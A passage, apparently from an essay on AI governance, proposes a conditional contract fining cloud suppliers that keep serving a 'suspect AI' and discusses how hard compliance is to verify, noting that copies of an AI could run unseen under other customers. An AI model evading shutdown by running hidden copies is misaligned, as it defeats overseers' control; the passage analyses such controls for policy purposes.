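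Suppliers could combine a promise with a penalty by signing a contract before any suspect AI appeared. The contract would take effect only once every supplier had signed, and would fine any supplier that served an AI after an agreed body had found the evidence against it strong enough. At 6 percent, an unavoidable fine above 4 would lead both suppliers to refuse and get 0 each instead of losing 2. A supplier would lose nothing by signing if the others didn't. But a single supplier could block the contract by not signing, and might demand a payment to join.

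Checking that suppliers had kept such a contract would be hard. Anthropic notes that training an AI is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. Running a finished AI would be even easier to hide. A cloud firm could let inspectors confirm that it had closed the AI's known account, but would find it much harder to show that no other customer was running a copy.
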